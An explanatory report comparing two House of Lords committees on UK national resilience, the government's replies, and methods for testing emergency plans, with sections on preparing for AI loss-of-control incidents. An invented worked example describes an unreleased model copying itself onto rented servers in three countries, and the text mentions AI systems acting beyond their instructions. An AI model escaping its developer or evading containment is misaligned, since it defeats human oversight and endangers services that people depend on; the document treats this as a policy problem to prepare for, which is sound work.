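Since 2020 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, has appointed two temporary committees to examine whether the country is ready for a national emergency. They had no members in common, and both concluded that the country was not ready. Several of the recommendations the second committee published in November 2026 closely resemble ones that ministers answered in March 2022.

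### The first committee

The Lords appointed the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 15 October 2020, seven months into the Covid-19 pandemic, to consider how the government assessed and planned for "disruptive national hazards". Lord Arbuthnot chaired it, and the other eleven members included Lord Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO, and Lord Rees, an astronomer who had helped found the Cambridge centre CSER.

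*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, explains that the members wanted to know whether the government had a reliable system for managing risks and could cope with events that nobody had predicted. They did not want to hold an inquiry into Covid-19. They received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions.

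The members first questioned the officials who ran the national risk assessment, then took evidence on particular subjects, including AI, biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear industry. They later heard from insurers, military witnesses, voluntary groups and local resilience forums. They finished in June 2021 with the minister responsible, Penny Mordaunt, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, whose answers they could test against seven months of evidence.

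The committee also had unusual access to the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Members read the "Official-Sensitive" version, though some risks in the assessment are classified higher, as "Secret". They published nothing about its contents but used it to check their conclusions, and they privately advised Mordaunt and her successor on how to improve the assessment. Readers have to trust the committee about what it saw, but its criticisms of the assessment carry more weight than they would if members had read only the public register.

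### Secrecy, central control and unlikely events

According to Lord Arbuthnot's speech in Parallel Parliament (2023), Roger Hargreaves of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat told the committee that other governments regarded the NSRA as a gold standard. The committee instead concluded that the assessment was not rigorous enough to justify people's confidence in it.

One of its main complaints was that government secrecy made it hard for local forums, councils, volunteers and businesses to get the information they needed to prepare. Members accepted that some secrets were necessary but thought the government "defaults to secrecy too readily", partly because officials feared criticism.

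The committee also found that central government kept control of planning without checking it properly. Each department wrote plans for its own risks, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no power to audit them. The committee wrote that ministers answered for their plans to the Cabinet Office and, "arguably, the Prime Minister". It could not be more definite after 29 sessions, so responsibility was probably unclear inside government too.

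The committee also found a bias against unlikely but very damaging events. Officials chose the roughly 130 risks in the 2019 assessment by how likely each was to happen within two years. The Treasury and spending departments made the bias worse by discouraging long-term spending on prevention. Members said that prevention was much cheaper than response. That is often true of floods, which recur, but a stockpile for an event that never happens saves no money. The better argument for buying it is that the event would be intolerable.

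The committee mainly recommended "generalised resilience", meaning staff, supplies and skills that would help in many emergencies, including unforeseen ones. But it also wanted a short list of risks that would have very severe consequences or need specialised plans. Members proposed adding a second matrix to the assessment, comparing each risk's impact with the country's vulnerability to it. This would suit new technologies, because officials can examine vulnerability even when they cannot estimate likelihood.

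### Technology in the 2021 report

The committee defined extreme risks as events that "would cause widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and stop the government from achieving its main aims. Unlike the definition of extreme technological risk, this one includes natural disasters and does not require the event to be unlikely. The committee also counted slow changes, such as bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics, as extreme risks.

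Members treated biotechnology as an immediate concern. The biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson testified that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing". The members devoted a separate passage to biological security, covering deliberate attacks and accidents, and recommended that the government renew its 2018 Biological Security Strategy, which it had not carried out.

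They also worried about dependence on digital systems. Severe space weather could disable satellite navigation, the internet and power supplies for weeks or longer. Because networks rely on one another, a failure in one could spread quickly.

AI had less influence on the conclusions. The committee took evidence on it but did not mention it in any of its 30 recommendations. In its summary, the committee focused on people who might use new technologies maliciously, which was reasonable in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. But it also repeated the 2008 risk register's distinction between natural hazards and malicious threats, which leaves no category for an AI system that escapes by accident.

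### The government's reply in March 2022

The government replied on 17 March 2022, about six weeks after the usual two-month period ended. The committee had ceased to exist on the day it published its report, according to UK Parliament's *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee*.

The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted nine recommendations outright, agreed with eighteen "in principle", refused one and part of another, and put off a decision on the remaining one. The table covers all 30, with similar ones grouped.

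| Recommendation, with its number | Reply | Reason or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Revive the ministers' subcommittee on threats and hazards (1) | Accepted | Ministers had already set one up |
| Create an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer (2) | In principle | They would wait for two reviews; a new body might weaken the accountability of those managing the risks |
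| Set a spending target for resilience (3) | In principle | They would explore investment in a coming resilience strategy |
| Train officials and ministers (4) | Accepted | They planned a UK Resilience Academy |
| Set out aims for international agreements and track diseases worldwide (5) | Accepted | They supported a World Health Organization network |
| Put local resilience forums on a statutory footing (6) | In principle | A review of the Civil Contingencies Act would consider the law |
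| Share more information with the forums (7, 9, 28) | In principle | They said they already shared it by default |
| Give the forums enough money (8) | Accepted | £7.5 million a year for three years |
| Agree how to communicate with the devolved governments (10) | Accepted | They would rewrite the central plan for running a crisis |
| Work with insurers on very large risks (11) | In principle | They would hold talks but did not want an unlimited guarantee |
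| Make infrastructure operators publish audited continuity plans, and require operators of essential services to notify regulators of near misses (12) | Refused | Departments already worked with operators; published plans might create security risks |
| Clarify the role of voluntary organisations (13) | Accepted | They would revise the guidance |
| Organise volunteers and pay them for missed work (14) | Payment refused | They gave no direct reason; they planned to try a reserve of current and former civil servants |
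| Send out a brochure every two years and publicise the risk register (15, 22) | In principle | They were still considering how to inform the public |
| Consider a residential course for leaders (16) | Accepted | They would report by June 2022 |
| Write plans for running the response to a pandemic and other major risks (17) | In principle | A pandemic plan was under way; the central plan suited most other risks |
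| Renew the Biological Security Strategy (18) | Accepted | They promised it for 2022 |
| Redesign the NSRA (19) | In principle | They agreed to use several scenarios where helpful and to look up to five years ahead |
| Consult businesses and volunteers on risks (20, 21, 23) | In principle | They would use the UK Resilience Forum, set up in 2021 |
| Measure departments' plans against independent standards (24) | In principle | They were designing their own standards |
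| Hold a yearly debate, audit departments and create a joint committee (25) | In principle | They accepted the debate and would welcome scrutiny by any new committee |
| Rename the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (26) | Deferred | A review was looking at all the crisis structures |
| Rehearse plans and publish the lessons (27) | In principle | They would issue guidance and restart a national programme of exercises |
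| Update public guidance (29) | Accepted | By the end of 2022 |
| Require off-site emergency plans for reservoirs (30) | In principle | They would consider it with a separate safety review |

The number of recommendations ministers accepted overstates how much they committed to do. The committee had asked them only to consider a course for leaders, so they could accept that recommendation without creating one. They did fund local forums, but £7.5 million shared among England's 38 forums comes to just under £200,000 each per year, which might pay for three or four staff.

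"In principle" often meant that ministers accepted the aim but not the method. The committee wanted an independent office to set standards, audit departments and publish its own view of the country's readiness. Ministers agreed that someone should check the plans, but described how they would improve checks inside government instead. They objected that a new body might make departments feel less responsible for their own risks. This can happen when people assume an inspector will catch their mistakes. But auditors inspect public spending without taking responsibility for it away from ministers, and the proposed office would not have run any plans itself.

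Ministers' stronger reason for refusing to look fifteen years ahead was that judgements about an attack became too uncertain after two years. Nobody can say confidently which terrorist groups will exist in 2041 or what they will want. But the committee had asked for the longer view mainly for slow-moving, unlikely and very severe risks, for which a rough description of what might become possible would still be useful. Ministers instead promised to assess chronic risks separately from acute ones. That separation later left AI outside the scored part of the risk register.

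They also put off many decisions. In 13 of their 30 answers, they referred to an unfinished resilience strategy, which appeared in December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework. When the Lords debated the committee's report the following month, one speaker welcomed a new head of resilience, a directorate and the revived subcommittee, and asked about an independent statutory body like the one that reports to Parliament on climate change, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). A witness later told another committee that the government had created neither an independent body nor an empowered chief risk officer, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

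### The second committee

The Lords appointed the National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026 and gave it until 30 November to report, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), a group that submitted evidence. The committee's remit was "to consider national resilience, including the role of local resilience". Its chair, Baroness Coussins, sits with no party, and its members included Lord Peach, a former head of the armed forces.

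According to its first transcript, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee began by hearing from witnesses from the National Audit Office, the Resilience Academy and local government. They could describe the system from outside ministers' offices. By 16 July the committee had held 20 public sessions. Hargreaves, who had spoken to the first inquiry's committee in 2020, appeared that day alongside the security minister, Angela Eagle.

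The appendices to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) record that members also went to Finland, visited the government's National Situation Centre, met university students and used a simulated emergency. The first committee had relied more on hearings, partly because it worked during the pandemic. British politicians can learn from a visit how Finland trains its leaders, but they cannot easily tell whether the same training would work in Britain, where most people have never done military service.

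### Emergencies that cause other emergencies

The second committee's main criticism was that most plans dealt with one emergency at a time. A department might have a plan for a power cut and another for a water shortage, but not for both in the same week. According to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026), Coussins gave an example of how one emergency could lead to another, in which a cyber attack causes a power cut, which stops transport and then empties the food shops.

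Plans that are sensible on their own can fail because they conflict with each other. For example, a hospital might plan to refuel its generators by tanker during a power cut, while the fuel company plans to suspend deliveries until the electricity returns. Neither would notice the conflict by reading its own plan.

The evidence on food and medicine shows that a few failures might cause widespread disruption. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports that nine companies supply about 94.5 per cent of the food sold through British supermarkets, using 131 distribution hubs. An attacker who disabled the ordering software at two or three of those companies could affect millions of people without damaging any farm or shop. Concentration also has advantages, because officials can meet all nine companies together and large companies can afford better security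 than small ones.

Britain's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. According to the committee, the country imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China. About 90 per cent of the world's supply of a chemical needed to make these drugs also comes from China. The health department requires an eight-week reserve of certain medicines. LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* reports that the committee considered this reserve important but asked ministers to check whether it covered enough products and would last through a long disruption.

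Antibiotics would be essential after an attack with anthrax, which is a bacterium, but they do not work against viruses. In an engineered influenza pandemic, a new antibiotics factory would help Britain treat patients who also developed bacterial pneumonia, but it would not help treat the influenza itself.

The committee found similar weaknesses in communications. BT, the telecommunications company, had access to two ships for repairing undersea cables, but one was French-owned and generally unavailable, and the other was 35 years old. Members also opposed the plan to switch off broadcast television, because people can still receive it when the internet fails.

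### How far the second committee considered AI

In their summary, members quoted the head of MI5 as saying that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to the development of biological weapons. News reports of their findings describe AI mainly as something that would make cyber attacks larger and more complex. The National also lists "malicious AI activity" among the emergencies that could set off others.

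The House of Lords National Resilience Committee treated AI as more than a source of cyber attacks, but chiefly as a tool that hostile people could use. None of the report's headings mentions AI. The summary does not discuss loss of control, and the closest main recommendation is for more domestic expertise in "emerging technologies". The committee's public notice, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), lists that recommendation under cyber resilience.

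Timing partly explains this. News of the Hugging Face breach came out on 16 July, the day of the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's twentieth session, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. The committee had only one public session left on its calendar, on 7 September, with a defence minister and Foreign Office officials. It could have added a session with the AI Security Institute in October, but it held that month's scheduled meetings in private.

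When the committee agreed its report, the government was already discussing the subject more directly than the committee did in its main recommendations. Seventeen days earlier, on 12 October, the AI minister told MPs that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He said Britain had to prepare for systems that might "act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

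Some of the committee's proposals would help in such an incident anyway. Backup communications would let officials coordinate if they could not trust their computers, and larger stocks of food would give engineers more time to restore payment systems. But the committee's summary and main recommendations do not include a way to find and stop copies of an escaped model.

### What the second committee wants

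The House of Lords National Resilience Committee asked the Prime Minister to appoint a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. A chief resilience officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the most senior grade in a department, would support the minister. The rank matters because the officer would have to challenge other permanent secretaries about their plans.

Ministers currently give each risk to the department that knows most about it, an arrangement Eagle defended at the hearing on 16 July. A resilience minister could keep that arrangement and settle disputes between departments, for instance over who would lead the response to an escaped AI model. But if other departments still held the money, staff and legal powers, the minister might be blamed for a disaster they had little power to prevent. The new post would also overlap with the Cabinet committee on AI that Andy Burnham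 announced two weeks after the report.

Members said that the government already had dozens of committees, plans and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, most of which were not connected to each other. They wanted one national strategy with clear responsibilities and measurable objectives. The National and IBTimes UK report that members gave the government six months to produce it, which would be mid-May 2027, but LBC reports that the six-month deadline was for appointing the minister.

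The committee also proposed a legal duty for companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests, which simulate a severe shock to see what fails. In its public notice, it said the requirements should be proportionate, with statutory duties for businesses essential to national resilience. Parliament would have to decide which businesses qualified. Food distributors and water companies are obvious candidates, but a list based on traditional utilities could easily leave out AI developers and cloud companies.

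Members also recommend giving local resilience forums a legal basis and long-term funding, creating regional coordination centres, and sending every household a booklet on preparing for emergencies. They want the government to publish how well Britain meets seven standards for civil preparedness that NATO countries agreed in 2016. A later committee could measure progress against these standards, which ministers have already accepted.

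The committee supported its case for spending on the proposed measures by saying that recovery from cyber attacks costs Britain £14.7 billion a year. The figure shows that the problem is expensive, but not that the measures would cost less than the damage they prevented.

### The Cabinet Office's response so far

A Cabinet Office spokesperson thanked the committee and said the government would "carefully review" the report, according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. The spokesperson did not accept or reject any recommendation. A formal reply is due in mid-January 2027 if ministers keep to the usual two months.

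The department defended its record by citing Be Ready, a three-year public information campaign, and Albiston Shadow, a home defence exercise planned for 2027. It also cited more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security, according to London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'*. These measures are substantial, and the committee had already welcomed the campaign, but they do not address the committee's complaint that nobody senior enough is in charge of the whole system.

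### The two inquiries compared

| | Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee | National Resilience Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2020 to December 2021 | January to November 2026 |
| Remit | Risk assessment and planning for "disruptive national hazards" | National resilience, including local resilience |
| Method | 99 submissions, 85 witnesses, 29 sessions, access to part of the NSRA | At least 20 public sessions, a simulated emergency, a visit to Finland |
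| Place of extreme technological risk | Evidence on AI and biosecurity; one recommendation on biosecurity, none on AI | AI appears mainly as a tool for attackers; no main recommendation on loss of control |
| Recommended twice: a senior official | A chief risk officer heading an independent office | A chief resilience officer supporting a minister |
| Recommended twice: local forums | A statutory footing and ring-fenced money | Statutory status and sustainable funding |
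| Recommended twice: duties on companies | Published and audited continuity plans for infrastructure operators | Routine stress tests |
| Recommended twice: public information | A brochure every two years | A booklet for every household, and an app |
| Recommended twice: training for leaders | A residential course, for consideration | A course modelled on Finland's |
| Recommended twice: linked emergencies | Cascading scenarios in the NSRA | Plans for several emergencies at once |
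| Government's reply | Nine accepted, eighteen agreed in principle | Formal reply not yet due |

The chief officer proposed in 2021 would have judged the government's readiness from outside, while the one proposed in 2026, despite the similar title, would help run the system. The second committee's main recommendations include no equivalent of the independent office proposed in 2021.

### Why the second committee repeated so much

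Neglect, or at least slowness, best explains some of the repetition. In 2022 ministers said they were assessing ways to inform the public, including the brochure. More than four years later, they had launched a campaign, but a second committee was still asking for a booklet. Sweden had already sent one to its households, so the idea was feasible. Ministers also said in 2022 that officials had agreed to use several scenarios for a single risk where this would help. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to do this, and most risks had one main scenario.

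The government did act in other areas. It created the Resilience Academy, renewed the Biological Security Strategy in 2023 and took on more responsibility for catastrophes that affect several departments. It has also appointed five local chief resilience officers in a trial with some of the forums, according to the UK Government (2026). Officials have mostly made changes they could carry out within existing structures.

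The repeated recommendations on laws and independent bodies reflect a disagreement. Hargreaves had warned the second committee against turning local forums into separate statutory bodies. Both committees heard evidence from the people who run the system and still wanted to change its legal basis. Conservative ministers put off the independent office in 2022, and a Labour government later declined to create the similar body that the Covid-19 inquiry had recommended. Governments of both main parties are unlikely to have avoided the same reform through forgetfulness. They may have believed that it would blur responsibility, or just disliked the idea of being inspected.

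The first committee made some of its recommendations easy to avoid. It asked for a "flexible and evidence-based" spending target but did not suggest a figure. It put nine changes to the NSRA into one recommendation, and combined a yearly debate, audits of departments and a new parliamentary committee in another. Ministers could accept the debate, agree with the rest in principle and do little more. But ministers are not responsible for all the lack of progress, because creating the parliamentary committee was Parliament's job, and the Lords appointed another temporary committee instead.

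Changed circumstances explain little of the repetition. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began three weeks before the 2022 reply, and the antibiotics factory closed three years after it. These events help to explain why the second committee added proposals on home defence and domestic manufacturing, but not why it repeated the first committee's calls to put local forums on a statutory footing and prepare for linked emergencies.

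The two committees' agreement is also less independent than it looks. Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, told the Lords in January 2023 that he and eight other members had given evidence to the first inquiry, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Rees also belonged to the commission. Britain has a fairly small group of resilience specialists, and committees that consult the same people tend to reach similar conclusions. The specialists may well be right, but the committees' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had consulted separate groups of experts.

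The first committee's proposals that the second committee left out of its main recommendations may matter more for extreme technological risk than those it repeated. One was a short list of very severe risks, where loss of control would have fitted naturally once officials began to take it seriously. Another would have required operators of essential services to notify regulators of near misses. Ministers rejected that requirement in 2022, but the idea has returned in another form. By October 2026, officials were examining how to report near misses involving AI.

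## Testing whether the plans would work

Officials can describe a plan convincingly even if nobody has opened it since they wrote it. A committee can ask for the records that usually accompany a workable plan, such as a duty rota, a supplier contract, bills for training, and a list of faults found in a rehearsal and then fixed. These are harder to produce at short notice than a strategy, and most would be of little use to an attacker.

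A committee can also ask what happened when somebody tested the plan. The main tests are capability audits, exercises, stress tests and reviews by a national audit office.

### Capability audits

In a capability audit, such as Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, officials list what a response would need and check how much of it they have. An audit is good at finding things that are missing altogether. If a plan for an engineered virus calls for 2,000 isolation beds and hospitals have 400, the shortage is clear without a rehearsal.

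An audit is worse at showing whether the parts work together. An auditor could confirm that the technical staff and the emergency contact list exist without noticing that the staff have never seen the list. An audit will also miss gaps in anything that nobody thought to include in it. In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) of 12 March, Eleanor Parker of the UK Resilience Academy, which trains emergency planners, described one way to make such omissions less likely. Planners start with a risk, work out its consequences and what people would need, and only then decide which capabilities to list.

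### Exercises

An exercise shows how people behave when they have to use the plan. In a tabletop exercise, they sit in a room and talk through a scenario. In a live exercise, they also move staff and equipment. Australia's Exercise Nexus, held in Canberra in June 2026, brought together more than 260 partners from government agencies and elsewhere to practise communication, coordination and decision-making, according to NEMA's *Exercise Nexus 2026* (2026). (NEMA is the country's emergency management agency.)

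Exercises are the best way to find out whether two departments both think they are in charge, or neither does. But everyone knows the date in advance, and the organisers may avoid a scenario that would embarrass their minister. In a tabletop exercise, a participant can also say "we would shut the servers down" without anyone finding out whether they could. A committee should ask which actions people carried out and which they only described.

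### Stress tests

Testers usually run a stress test on paper. Suppose a hospital stores 36,000 litres of generator fuel and burns 300 litres an hour, so its supply lasts 120 hours. If the fuel company can resume deliveries 96 hours after a power cut, the hospital has 24 hours to spare. But if cold weather raises consumption to 400 litres an hour, the fuel lasts only 90 hours and the generators stop six hours before deliveries resume.

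The best-known stress test is the one US regulators ran on 19 large banks in 2009. They estimated each bank's losses in a deep recession, published the results and told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion in total. People took the test seriously in large part because it had consequences. Two British parliamentary committees have called for stress tests, one for an AI-driven shock to financial markets and the other for businesses essential to national resilience.

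Stress testing suits things that can be counted. Regulators can compare a bank's losses with its capital, but there is no equivalent figure for a government's ability to contain an escaped AI model. Officials could measure some parts of that ability, such as the hours they would need to reach every large cloud company. The result also depends on the shock that the testers choose, so a committee should ask how much worse the shock could have been before the system failed.

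### National audit offices

A national audit office works for the legislature and can see government papers that a committee cannot. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) tracks public spending and examines what it bought. Its findings on severe space weather, including the shortage of exercises, came from outside the departments that wrote the plans.

In March 2026 Sian Jones, a director at the NAO, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that government was generally much better at response than at preparedness. Her colleague Mfon Akpan said it handled well-known risks such as flooding well but tended to struggle with more novel ones. These judgements draw on a series of studies, so they carry more weight than a witness's impression of one department.

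The NAO does not audit local government, and Akpan said that its knowledge of variation between areas came from central government. The NAO also cannot question the merits of a policy. It could report that the government had spent money badly on preparing for an AI emergency, but if ministers had decided not to prepare for one, it would have little to examine.

### Planning for capabilities instead of scenarios

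Any audit of preparedness for AI emergencies needs a list of what the state should be able to do. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to build one. Officials usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues object to this approach because a plan built around one scenario rarely works well in another. They point out that Britain's influenza plans did not allow for people spreading a virus before they had symptoms.

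Their method has three steps. They begin with a library of scenarios covering four classes of risk: loss of control, AI-enabled biological attack, AI-enabled cyber attack and the concentration of power. To avoid favouring particular scenarios, they describe each class using three questions, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination.

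Next, they rate each capability against each scenario. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off computing power or containing a model that customers are already using. The list has 65 capabilities. The actions include detecting, verifying, monitoring, containing, repairing, restoring services, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The targets range from the models to the infrastructure they run on.

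| Rating | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome, from 1 to 3? |
| Side effects | How much harm would using it cause, from 1 to 3? |

The last step is to choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and does no severe harm. Another might count only those in which the capability would stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions helps in nearly every scenario and ranked near the top under most rules, but it would stop the crisis by itself in only 4 per cent of the 28 scenarios (about one). Containing a deployed model would do so in 32 per cent (about nine).

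#### The gaps it reports

The pilot team judged that governments could not usually improvise what they needed. The shortfall was largest for loss of control (62 per cent) and concentration of power (57 per cent). It was smaller for biological attack (38 per cent) and cyber attack (36 per cent), where health and cyber security agencies already have some of the necessary staff and machinery.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 95 per cent chance of working, all of them would work only 54 per cent of the time. A response could therefore get high marks on every item in an audit and still fail almost half the time.

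Four capabilities mattered only in the scenarios that threatened human survival: containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A committee worried about the worst outcomes could ask about all four in a single hearing.

The numbers are weak evidence, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Members of the team rated the capabilities themselves, and a full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements. Most of their scenarios would also be impossible in the slowest of the five futures that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. The ratings assume a generally competent government, so they show only what a response would demand. Someone would still have to audit which capabilities Britain or any other country has.

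Governments could act on two of their recommendations cheaply and without further research. They could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and they could check whether they already have working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. In August, the team found that nobody in the British government was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would require. The programme that ministers announced in October might fill that gap, and a committee could ask whether it does.

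### American gaps and Chinese plans

Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had examined whether the US government could detect a threat from AI, get the news to the right people and respond. In one of its scenarios, a company uses AI to automate its research until its staff can no longer check the work. Some employees are alarmed but do not know which official to call. A junior official who heard from them might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research is dangerous.

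Their remedies included regular interviews with researchers at the leading companies, a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, a dedicated preparedness office and regular drills. For stolen or published models, they focused mainly on prevention, because nobody can recall the copies.

When Wasil and colleagues wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers to give the federal government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since passed reporting laws, so a state government might now learn of an incident before the federal government does. The scenario was speculative in 2024, but by July 2026 many employees of frontier AI companies thought fully automated research was close.

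Passing on a warning is still a problem. Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after an alert, and they had far more technical knowledge than most officials would have.

China has gone further in writing AI into its emergency plans. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, China issued guidelines for companies offering generative AI, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases China uses for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

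The paper recommends requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which commit them in advance to specific precautions if their models reach specific dangerous abilities. It compares these policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. They cover the first two phases, so a government that relied on them would still need to arrange the response. The paper suggests responding by restricting access to the dangerous model and having cloud companies suspend the hardware it runs on. For recovery, it recommends no-blame investigations and regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

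Written commitments have proved unreliable in China and elsewhere. Of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Chinese regulators did act quickly in early 2026, when they restricted an AI agent called OpenClaw in state-owned firms and government agencies because of worries about data security. But telling state bodies not to install a program is much easier than finding a model already running on other people's computers.

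### Exercise Cygnus and the Covid-19 Inquiry

In October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the devolved administrations, the NHS, local resilience forums and prisons spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise was set in the seventh week of the outbreak, when services would be under severe strain. The organisers found that the plans would not be enough, and they listed 22 detailed lessons. For example, participants doubted that social care could look after the patients hospitals planned to discharge early.

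When Covid-19 arrived just over three years later, officials had completed only eight of the 22, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers had also kept the findings secret, so nobody outside government could ask about progress.

It is hard to know how many lives the other 14 would have saved, since they concerned influenza. The exercise also led officials to draft a pandemic bill, which ministers used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Officials could finish the draft and keep it until it was needed, while expanding social care would have required money every year.

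The Inquiry published its first report in July 2024, with ten recommendations. It recommended that the four governments of the United Kingdom rehearse a pandemic together at least every three years, publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months, and publish an action plan within six months. It also recommended that they use red teams, outsiders who look for flaws in a plan. The deadlines help committees because they are easy to check. If an exercise ends on 30 November, members can ask for the findings in March and the action plan in June.

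The Inquiry's most ambitious proposal was an independent statutory body, but ministers declined to create it and chose panels of experts instead. In March 2026 Parker described the panels as pilots. In April Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied to an MP who had asked which plans the UK Resilience Academy had scrutinised. He said the Cabinet Office had developed an independent assurance programme, using experts from outside government, for the most significant risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (Parallel Parliament, *UK Resilience Academy*, 2026).

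Such experts may well find faults that officials missed. But the Cabinet Office runs the programme, whereas a statutory body could publish its criticism without permission. The panels will also have no reason to examine loss of control if the secret assessment, like the public register, has no acute entry for it.

### The exercises since, and the next one

In July 2025 ministers announced the largest national pandemic exercise ever, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), and that autumn they held it as Exercise Pegasus. The government published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and Hansard's *National Resilience* (2026) records a minister telling MPs that the strategy built on the exercise's findings. Cygnus took much longer to produce a result. A strategy can still leave out awkward findings, so a committee should compare the strategy with the findings and ask who is responsible for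 correcting each fault.

In the next large exercise, Albiston Shadow, ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days in 2027 responding to simulated "hybrid" attacks, in which a hostile state does serious damage without starting an open war. LondonLovesBusiness' *Britain prepares for ‘largest homeland defence exercise in decades’* gives cyber operations, sabotage, espionage and disinformation as examples. According to Langford (2026) in *Britain’s biggest home defence drill named Albiston Shadow*, officials will try out the revised War Book. Defence Online (2026) reports that the exercise will complement one NATO is planning.

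The armed forces will run their own exercises at home and overseas at the same time. Lieutenant General Paul Griffiths, who commands military support within the United Kingdom, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that commanders want to see how the demands of defending the country conflict with those of helping allies abroad (*Corrected oral evidence*, 21 May 2026). Two plans can each look adequate on their own even when both rely on the same reservists, and running them together is a good way to reveal the overlap.

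None of these British exercises has a publicly stated aim of testing loss of control. Cygnus and Pegasus were about disease, and ministers have presented Albiston Shadow as a test against hostile states. But officials may have held smaller exercises in private, and the precise scenario for 2027 is secret, according to LBC's *UK to hold biggest home defence exercise in decades*. In the United States, the federal cyber security agency ran a tabletop exercise with companies in June 2024, but it concerned a security incident affecting an AI system, not an AI system escaping from its developer.

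A committee can ask whether any exercise has covered loss of control, and ministers could answer without disclosing the scenario. If none has, there is still time to add an episode to the Albiston Shadow exercise. In it, officials would look for a hostile state behind an attack when no state was responsible. Many responses to hybrid attacks, such as expelling diplomats or threatening retaliation, would then be useless.

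### A worked example: an escaped model on British servers

In this invented case, a British cloud company notices unexplained activity on a Friday evening. On Saturday an American developer confirms that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented servers in three countries, including Britain. Some of the British servers also run the booking systems of several hospitals. The table covers the emergency from the first warning to the return of normal service.

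| Step | Question for the committee | Document that would answer it | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Who would tell the government, and how quickly? | Reporting agreements with developers and cloud companies, and records of test calls at weekends | Officials expect to hear from the developer but have no agreement with the cloud company |
| Authority to act | Who could order the servers off if their owner refused? | The crisis plan naming a lead department, with legal advice and a draft order | Two departments name each other, or lawyers have never considered this case |
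| Containment | Who would look for other copies, and how would they know when to stop? | A rota of technical staff, and agreed contacts at cloud companies and in foreign governments | The plan ends when the first servers go off |
| Continuity of services | Which essential services use those servers, and how long could they manage without them? | A list of dependencies, and the hospitals' latest test of working on paper | The backup system belongs to the same cloud company |
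| Recovery | Who would decide that it was safe to reconnect? | Written criteria for reconnecting, and a list of lessons with names and deadlines | The developer certifies its own model as contained |

Ministers could share some of these documents with a committee only in private. But the Amber Book, central government's crisis plan, has been public since April 2025, according to the UK Government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Members could start by asking officials to show how it would apply on that Saturday morning.

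They should also add up how long each step takes. Suppose the cloud company takes 10 hours to contact the developer, the developer takes 14 to confirm the escape and call the government, officials take 8 to settle who is in charge, lawyers take 12 to prepare an order, and the cloud company takes 6 to carry it out. None of these delays would cause alarm on its own, but together they come to 50 hours. If officials had a draft order ready and the lawyers needed only 2 hours, the total would fall to 40. A committee that heard from each organisation on a different day might never calculate the total.

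The hardest decision is whether to contain the model or keep services running. Turning the servers off might stop the model, but hospitals would have to cancel operations and would lose appointments. An official who had never discussed this with the hospitals would probably hesitate, and might be right to. Ministers need to know who would make the decision, and that person should have practised it, even if ministers don't settle every case in advance.

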